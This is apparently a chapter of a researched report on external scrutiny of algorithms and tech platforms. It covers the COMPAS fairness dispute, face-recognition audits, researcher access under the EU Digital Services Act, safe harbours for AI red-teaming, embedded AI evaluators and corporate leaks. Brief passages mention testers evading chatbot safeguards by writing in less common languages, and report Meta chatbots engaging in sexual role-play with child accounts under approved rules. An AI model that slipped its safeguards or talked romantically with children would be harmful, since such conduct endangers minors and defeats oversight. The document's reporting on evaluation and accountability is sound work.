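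Suppose Northpointe had built a score that met its own standard of fairness, with 60% of flagged people in each group reoffending, and that also missed 40% of the reoffenders in each group. The false positive rate for each group would then be 0.4 times its ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders. Because that ratio was higher for Black defendants, their false positive rate would still be 42%, compared with 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was 21 percentage points rather than 16, partly because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

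Adjusting the formula cannot remove this conflict. A risk score can have both predictive parity and equal error rates only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. A county could raise the cutoff for Black defendants until the false positive rates matched. But flagged Black defendants would then be more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, and officials would be treating people with the same score differently because of race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan independently proved a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

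A judge wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, which is Northpointe's measure, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, which is ProPublica's. Chouldechova works out how a gap in ProPublica's measure can affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants more time. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added 100 days in custody, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about 21 more days there, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

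The first version of Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) looked only at people charged with misdemeanours, the least serious category, and grouped them by number of previous offences. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate, including those with few previous offences, so a minority of defendants with long criminal records does not fully explain the gap.

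Unequal error rates alone do not establish ProPublica's headline finding that COMPAS was "biased against blacks", because a score that fully met Northpointe's standard would also produce them. But meeting that standard does not settle whether it is acceptable to detain people based on the score. That depends on how much harm a wrong flag does, and COMPAS was wrong about more than a third of the people it flagged.

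ProPublica and Northpointe also both used arrests to measure crime. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and the scores would repeat that difference while still looking equally predictive for both groups. Neither could correct for this, because nobody has a full record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

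### An error in the data

ProPublica published its data and code, and researchers used them so widely that the data became a standard test for research on fair algorithms. No one reported a serious mistake in the data for three years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by assessment date and found that after 1 April 2014 the two-year file contained only people who had reoffended.

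The reporters had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so they could follow someone for a full two years only if the assessment took place before April 2014. They correctly dropped later cases with no new arrest, since those people still had time to reoffend within the two years. But they kept 998 later cases in which the person had already reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate they calculated from 36.2% to 45.1%.

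The correction barely changes ProPublica's central finding. The false positive rates stay the same, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the error added none of those. The false negative rate hardly changes for Black defendants and rises by about one percentage point for white defendants. Barenstein found that the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others.

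The figures Northpointe relied on change much more in the corrected data. The share of flagged people who reoffended falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. This puts the two groups slightly further from predictive parity. The base rates also fall, to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, but they still differ, so the conflict between the two standards remains.

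Northpointe and the three researchers who defended its scores had used the same file and also missed the error, which was the largest in the investigation. They had examined the investigation closely and had every reason to attack it, so a hostile review does not guarantee that the data are sound. An outsider could find and fix the mistake only because ProPublica had released the file.

### What happened to COMPAS

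The investigation changed research and public debate far more than the product. It helped prompt New York City to set up its task force on automated decisions, and it became the standard example in a new field of computer science. Two months after the story appeared, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could keep considering COMPAS scores at sentencing if they saw written warnings about the scores' limits.

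Northpointe now trades as Equivant and still sells COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 completed assessments in the year to June 2025 and spending of $1,156,321 on the software suite that includes it. Wisconsin's prison and probation staff use the scores to decide how closely to supervise people and which programmes to offer them. A high score can therefore bring help as well as restrictions, so a false positive is less clearly harmful here than before trial. The University of Oxford's *United States of America*, a survey of AI in the American justice system, still lists COMPAS among the tools that courts use before trial and at sentencing.

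Secrecy about these tools has eased somewhat. NAPSA, the national association of pretrial services agencies, recommends transparent tools that are developed by non-profits and tested on the local population. It also quotes criticism of Northpointe for withholding COMPAS's factors and weights. Equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* advertises a shorter version of COMPAS, COMPAS-R Core, in which the weight of each question is "clear and easy to explain". The company says customers asked for this and doesn't mention ProPublica.

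COMPAS's customers are corrections departments, not the people it scores. A department that accepted Northpointe's measure of fairness had no obvious reason to stop buying the tool. No court or regulator with power over the company had adopted a rule making unequal false positive rates unlawful, so none was ready to act on ProPublica's finding.

### Gender Shades and the firms it named

Tests of face-analysis software brought much quicker changes. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, a test of products that guess whether a photographed person is a man or a woman. Developers already measured accuracy on standard sets of photographs, but about 80% or more of the faces in two leading sets were light-skinned, so a product could fail on darker faces and still score well.

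Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, on a scale used by dermatologists, and in spring 2017 ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall error rates ranged from 6% to 12%, but they were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women.

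The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, is one of the few studies designed to find out whether an outside test changed anything. In August 2018, they ran the same photographs through the three products again and added products from two companies the first test had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
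|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women in 2018 was close to those of IBM and Face++ a year earlier, even though *Gender Shades* had by then attracted worldwide coverage and publicly explained its test method. A damaging finding about one firm apparently does not make its competitors fix the same fault, at least not within a few months.

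The comparison is suggestive, but Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, which may also have been improving from a worse start. It also covers only five companies, and the named ones may have had other reasons to update their systems. The named companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so some of the improvement could be specific to well-lit official portraits. Still, drops in error rates of 18 to 30 percentage points in little over a year are hard to explain by routine updates alone, especially since they were largest for the group with the worst results in the audit.

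The companies could also use better training data to reduce errors for darker-skinned women without increasing them for anyone else. If a product makes almost no errors, measures of fairness no longer conflict. Northpointe could not resolve the conflict this way, because nobody can predict nearly that accurately who will be arrested.

Amazon disputed the follow-up, saying that guessing gender is a different task from recognising an individual and that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version of its software. The first objection is correct, so neither audit can show how often police using the software would identify the wrong person.

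### The Rekognition test and the police moratorium

Records requests by ACLU affiliates revealed in May 2018 that Amazon was selling Rekognition, its face recognition software, to a sheriff's office in Oregon and to police in Orlando, Florida. In July, the ACLU spent $12.33 testing the software. It loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the faces of all 535 members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Eleven of those 28 members (39%) were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

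The error rate of about 5% per person searched reflects a much lower rate per comparison, because each search compared one face with 25,000 others, making roughly 13 million comparisons in all. Even a very low error rate per comparison will produce false matches in a large enough collection of photographs, and police databases can contain millions.

Amazon objected to the ACLU's confidence threshold. Rekognition gives each possible match a similarity score and reports only those that meet a minimum set by the customer. The ACLU had left this at the default of 80%. Amazon said it recommended 99% for police, and that 80% was suitable for recognising things like hot dogs or chairs. It said it had run a similar search at 99%, against more than 850,000 faces, with no false matches of members of Congress. It also complained that the ACLU had not published its photographs or detailed results, which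 is a fair criticism because others would want to repeat the test.

The objection weakens the ACLU's finding as a measure of how accurate Rekognition could be with the right settings. But Amazon recommended the higher threshold without enforcing it, and the Oregon sheriff's office told the technology site Gizmodo in January 2019 that it did not set a threshold. A test at the default setting was therefore a reasonable guide to what a careless customer might get, although in a real investigation an officer would also look at the results.

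Several of the misidentified lawmakers wrote to Amazon asking for an explanation, but the company kept selling Rekognition. In May 2019, its shareholders overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to stop sales to governments. On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of the software, which it extended indefinitely the following year.

The timing makes it hard to credit the tests alone for Amazon's pause. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, and protests against police racism had spread nationwide. IBM said on 8 June that it was leaving the general face recognition business, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. Amazon said in a short statement that its pause might give Congress time to pass suitable rules. It did not mention the protests or the ACLU.

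For nearly two years, the evidence against Rekognition had not been enough to stop Amazon from selling it to police. The protests put pressure on companies to respond, and the earlier tests probably help to explain why they chose face recognition. Amazon also gave up little, since few police departments were known to use Rekognition. Departments that wanted face recognition could still buy it from other companies that had made no such promise.

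The error rates from 2017 and 2018 no longer describe the technology. IBM has left the market, and Microsoft decided in 2022 to withdraw the feature that guesses gender. In tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, the best face recognition algorithms now miss the right person in about one in a thousand searches of 12 million police photographs, when set so that they rarely return the wrong person. In 2019, NIST reported that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some ethnic groups as for others. Weaker products still show differences between groups, but NIST found that a few of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in searches of large databases.

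Those results come mostly from clear photographs, but police often have a blurred frame from a security camera. Officers may also not check a match properly. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after face recognition matches, in most cases without basic checks such as confirming an alibi.

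## Permission to test platforms and AI models

Most outside tests need some cooperation from the company, even if it only has to leave the tester's accounts open. A company that objects to a test has several ways to stop it.

### How companies stop a test

Terms of service, the contract that users accept when they sign up, commonly forbid fake accounts and scraping. A company can enforce them by closing the tester's account without going to court, or by suing for breach of contract. It can also close its application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software requests data in bulk. In the United States, it can threaten to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986. The act applies to anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation or "exceeds authorized access", and prosecutors can also bring charges under it.

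Facebook closed researchers' accounts to stop the Ad Observatory, a New York University project on political advertising run by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. Facebook kept a public archive of political advertisements, but it did not show how advertisers had targeted each one. The researchers therefore built a browser extension that copied the advertisements people saw and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing them. About 16,000 volunteers installed it. In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers end the project and delete the data. They carried on, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts. This also cut off their access to the archive's API, which was separate from the extension.

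Facebook said it was protecting privacy and cited a consent order it had accepted from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the order had not required the ban. Facebook also complained that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. But those people were mainly advertisers, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found that it did not collect volunteers' own posts or information about their friends.

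The company, by then renamed Meta, shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the next presidential election. Newsrooms had relied on the tool to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting the most attention. CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, included some data that it had lacked, such as how many views a post had. But the library was open only to academic and non-profit researchers who applied, so most news organisations lost access.

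### What American courts have settled

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, filed in 2016, the ACLU sued the federal government to remove the threat of prosecution. It represented four academics and the publisher of *The Intercept*, a news site. The academics wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for race and sex discrimination, and they feared that breaking the websites' terms would be a crime under the CFAA. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that it would not be a crime. Because the academics no longer faced the threat they had sued over, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research. Other courts do not have to follow his ruling because he is a trial judge.

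The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The court compared this to asking whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether a written policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

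Neither decision affects contract law. In 2022, an appeals court found that the CFAA probably did not bar hiQ Labs, a data company, from scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Watchdogs face contract claims too. X brought one against the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023. A company can also close a tester's account, even if it loses in court.

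### A right of access in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms and search engines to give researchers data if at least 10% of the EU's population visits them each month. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service, such as posts and the number of likes. Researchers apply to the company itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include illegal content and threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Researchers at non-profit organisations qualify, as do those at universities.

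Article 40(4) covers data that outsiders can't see, which might include the results of a platform's internal experiments. A regulator must first vet applicants, who must belong to an organisation whose main purpose is research. A non-profit that mostly campaigns may therefore be able to get public data but not internal data. Being a journalist gives no right to either kind. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom might qualify for public data by presenting an investigation as research, but a commercial newspaper would struggle to meet the independence condition. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) urged the EU to extend access to investigative journalists and more non-profits. The European Commission's delegated act of July 2025, which sets detailed rules for access to internal data, did not change who qualifies.

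Those rules took effect on 29 October 2025, when the Commission opened an online portal for applications. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters, often Ireland, decides whether to approve the researcher and, if so, sends the request to the company. The company has 15 days to object, because it does not have the data or because handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A company that objects has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

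Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, draw on their experience of a pilot programme for the new system. They expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and warned that early requests would be slow, partly because researchers, regulators and university data protection officers have different priorities. In meetings with platforms, they also encountered reluctance to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them.

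### What researchers receive

Most large platforms meet the public-data duty by offering a research API. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much these APIs leave out. They ran one fake account on Instagram during the 2024 American election campaign and another on TikTok around Germany's election in February 2025, both following mostly political content. They recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts as the accounts received them, then looked for the same posts through the research APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

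The Instagram figure reflects a rule that Meta has since relaxed. For much of the study, researchers could get full data only from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current threshold would have excluded about 2.5% of the posts.

On TikTok, most of the gap probably comes from posts that disappeared. By 4 March 2025, 23% of the recorded posts had disappeared from the platform because their creators had deleted or hidden them or TikTok had removed them. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher who relies on the API will therefore miss much of the material that caused concern, including posts that many people saw before they disappeared.

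The research API omits much of the information attached to the posts it provides. Instagram sent 236 data fields to the browser with one post that Bekavac and Mayer examined, but the API returned only 100. Some of the missing fields may only help to display the page, but others have names that suggest they record fact-checks, warnings or limits on sharing. This information would help a researcher see what Meta had done about a harmful post.

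Meta also allows researchers only 1,000 queries a week and 500,000 comments. A single post can use up the comment allowance, since the most popular post in the study had about 3.2 million comments. Researchers have to work in an environment that the platform controls or approves, and may need permission to take their results out.

Bekavac and Mayer cite a Commission review in which researchers who had applied to platforms for data reported unexplained rejections and waits of weeks or months. Platforms had refused some requests, saying the project was not exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, and some platforms wanted to see draft publications before release. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, public data about the German election, and X challenged the order.

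The Commission has started to enforce the duty. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were breaking the rules on public data because their procedures were burdensome and their tools gave incomplete or unreliable results. Less than three weeks later, Meta lowered its follower threshold to 100, although it had made a larger cut the year before. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly over its paid blue ticks and advertising archive. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has since given binding commitments on other matters, including how users challenge moderation decisions.

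The DSA also requires platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, but these audits are a weak substitute for researchers' own tests. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents and interviewing managers, and they judged the same legal duties inconsistently. The paper cites an earlier test of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations, which found the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed this.

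### What AI testers need to see

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, and testers have found serious faults that way. For example, they have got round safety measures by writing in less common languages. But they often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter, and the company may change the model during a study. Other people's conversations are private, so there is no public feed to scrape. Testers would need the company's usage logs to estimate how often a chatbot gives real users dangerous advice.

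Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers can then run the model on their own computers, examine its inner workings and modify it, without needing an account that the company could close. But the weights do not show what the developer trained the model on, what the developer's own tests found or how its staff use unreleased versions. To learn this, an evaluator needs internal documents and interviews with staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise while a company is developing it and using it internally. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it benefits if they accept this argument.

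The EU's AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to access AI models or their data, as Hartmann and colleagues point out. The DSA may partly fill the gap. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and newly designated services have four months to comply. Researchers can therefore only now begin to request ChatGPT data under Article 40 of the DSA. Most of the data they would want is not public, so they will usually need a regulator's approval.

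### Safe harbours

AI companies' terms can forbid even simple tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much safety research, such as getting round a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. In its terms, the company warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

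Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies voluntarily make two promises, a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would agree not to sue good-faith researchers, to treat their work as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and to waive any terms that forbade it. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved under their existing policies for security researchers. The promises would not protect researchers from criminal charges, for example if a test made an image generator produce illegal pictures.

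After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to some research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Adoption is voluntary, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes, so the safe harbour does not protect researchers who test a company that has not adopted it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but the policy does not bind companies and may not cover tests for discrimination.

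### Evaluators by invitation

The leading AI companies have recently moved faster to bring in evaluators they choose than to protect those they haven't invited. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors at the start of 2026 mostly had the same access as the public and depended on the companies' goodwill. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 researchers and others responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company.

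Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that has been its commercial partner since December 2025. This partnership looks like the kind of tie the letter warned against.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study selected internal tests and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant further access. It can ask Transluce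 to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Transluce says that this is not employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restricted than what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. One useful safeguard is that Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Readers will at least be able to judge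 how much the evaluators could see.

All these evaluators work under agreements with the companies, so they are internal auditors in the sense used earlier, even when, like Transluce, they take no payment. New state laws in Illinois and California make little difference to outsiders, because neither gives newsrooms or advocacy groups a right to test anything. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California will let evaluators apply for official approval, but no company has to let them in.

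### Whether vetting meets the companies' concerns

Companies have real reasons to limit access, and privacy is probably the strongest. Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic's app, so a university post does not guarantee that someone will handle personal information properly. Article 40 deals with most of this risk by requiring checks on who the researchers are, who funds them and how they will store the data. Deleted posts are a harder problem. TikTok makes researchers refresh their data at least every 30 days and discard posts that have disappeared, which protects people who regret what they posted but also destroys evidence of what the platform recommended. Privacy is a poor reason for withholding a platform's own moderation labels, though, because they mostly record the company's decisions.

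Security is a reasonable concern too, since a published method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards can help criminals. Delaying publication gives the company time to fix the fault. Account bans do less good, because criminals can ignore the terms that keep honest researchers away. The company still has to tell researchers from criminals, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers' accounts.

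Trade secrets seldom justify refusing all access, because researchers can examine confidential material in a secure environment and leave it out of their reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over what an AI evaluator may see. The evaluator would also report what it could not assess, so that a company could not pass the evaluation by withholding evidence.

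Vetting works less well when the company under study controls it. For research on the 2020 American election, Meta worked with about two dozen outside academics. A later analysis, cited by Pierri and colleagues and co-written by one of them, found that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms at the time. The published research did not disclose this and made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. The project's official independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that regulation like the DSA was indispensable.

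Even a regulator's vetting takes months and reveals to the company what the researcher is looking for, so it is a poor fit for a reporter following a tip. It also leaves researchers dependent on data the company supplies. Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps in the official data only by using fake accounts, which were hard to reconcile with the platforms' research terms. They want the EU to let researchers scrape public data from registered accounts or approved internet addresses, so that platforms could recognise the researchers and researchers could check the data they are given.

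## Leaks and whistleblowers

Insiders can prove that a secret programme exists. Without them, journalists and civil society groups may not know which records to request or which systems to test. Insiders can also prove what the people running a programme knew, which a test of the system cannot show. That knowledge often determines how a court or regulator responds, because hiding a known danger is more serious than missing one.

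A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Some tell a manager or a regulator. Others leak documents to a journalist, and the law gives them much less protection.

### Two lawsuits, before and after Snowden

Two surveillance cases brought by the ACLU come close to a natural experiment on the value of a leaked document. The first challenged Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages, on behalf of lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations that exchanged sensitive messages with people abroad. The plaintiffs expected the government to intercept some of these, and had taken costly steps to keep their conversations private.

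In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, decided in February 2013, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the challengers lacked standing. They had "no actual knowledge" of whom the government was targeting, so their claim depended on guesses that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 rather than another power, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages, and catch the challengers' own messages in the process. The money they had spent on precautions did not count as an injury, because they had spent it out of fear of something that might never happen.

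The challengers warned that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The majority disagreed, partly because the government had said it would notify criminal defendants when it used evidence from this surveillance, and those defendants could then object. But the Justice Department was not notifying defendants whose cases relied on evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. It changed its practice only later that year.

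In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act Authority* recounts that *The Guardian*'s first report revealed a court order requiring Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The records listed the phone numbers and the length of each call but not what anyone said. Three months earlier, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

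The ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued on 11 June. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the programme was unlawful. The government had relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the judges held that this did not cover everyone's phone records. Standing was no longer an obstacle, because the judges found that the ACLU "need not speculate" that the government had collected its records (quoted in emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215*, 2015).

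The two cases concerned different laws, which considerably weakens the comparison. Surveillance under Section 702 targets selected foreigners, so a leaked description of the programme would not have shown whose messages it had collected. The phone programme covered everybody's calls, so one order proved that the ACLU's records were included.

Two later cases help separate the effect of the leak from the effect of the law:

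- *Obama v. Klayman* concerned the same phone programme and the same leaked order. In August 2015, another appeals court threw out an injunction against the programme because the challengers used Verizon Wireless, and the order named a different Verizon company.
- *Wikimedia v. NSA*, another ACLU case, concerned Section 702. In 2017, an appeals court let Wikimedia's claim go ahead, relying on what had become public about the NSA's monitoring of internet cables. In 2021, the same court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

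A leak can therefore get a case into court under either law, but the challengers in *Klayman* and *Wikimedia* still lost. The ACLU won because the leaked document named its own phone company and the government quickly admitted that the programme existed.

In their ruling, the judges refused to order an immediate halt to the programme, with Section 215 due to expire on 1 June 2015, and did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. Sack, one of the three judges, pointed out in a concurring opinion in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress could overrule the decision by passing a new law. The Congressional Research Service report *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* described Congress as already divided over whether to renew the section, limit it or let it lapse.

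Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June, a day after the section expired, and bulk collection ended that November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the government needed the surveillance court's approval to search them for a specific term, such as a phone number. The act also created a duty for the government to publish the court's important rulings, but it has failed to publish the 2026 ruling that EPIC is suing for. The expiry date helped the reformers a great deal because supporters of the programme needed a vote to keep it and could not just wait for the scandal to pass.

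### What Facebook's researchers had found

Even before a leak, outsiders often suspect that a company's product causes harm, but an insider can show that the company's own staff suspected it too. In August 2021, two US senators asked Facebook for its internal research on young people's mental health. The company replied with a six-page letter that left the research out. *The Wall Street Journal* published some of the research a month later in a series called the Facebook Files.

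The source was Frances Haugen, a product manager who had copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving Facebook. One internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from some of Facebook's normal enforcement, although the company had told its Oversight Board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions.

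Facebook objected that the *Journal* had misread the slide. The figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. Facebook said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. The objection is reasonable if the slide is used as proof that Instagram damages teenagers, since a survey of what girls believe can't establish what caused their distress. But the documents proved that Facebook's researchers had warned colleagues about a possible harm while the company was playing it down in public.

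Haugen also sent complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, arguing that Facebook had misled its shareholders about these problems. The SEC was a sensible place to raise concerns about teenagers because American law protects people who report securities violations, but had no equivalent protection for someone reporting that a lawful product was hurting children.

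Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram on 27 September 2021, two weeks after the series began. Haugen testified to the Senate in October, and a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation in November. In October 2023, more than 40 states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, alleging that it had designed its products to keep children hooked and had misled the public about the dangers. The states could then use discovery to get many more documents than Haugen had taken. They might have investigated without the leak, but they would have known less about what to ask for.

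The leak also gave Meta a reason to write less down. Facebook soon restricted access to some internal discussions about safety. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality products. They alleged that, since Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety. If the employees are right, a leak can make later ones less informative by leading the company to do less of the research they would reveal.

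### Meta's rules for chatbots

Reporters tested Meta's chatbots a few months before they obtained the company's rules for them, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to children. Meta called the test so "manufactured" that it was hypothetical. The company still tightened some controls, but its reply suggested that the reporters had manipulated the chatbots into doing something Meta had never intended.

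On 14 August, Reuters reported on a leaked document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. It listed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable and gave examples. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, so the company could no longer blame the testers. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistakes, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

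Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the story appeared, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety before the end of the month. On 29 August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. Meta had removed the offending passages before the story was published, so it seems to have acted because it expected publicity, not because it was ordered to. This made the correction quick but left Meta alone to decide how far it went.

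### OpenAI's exit agreements

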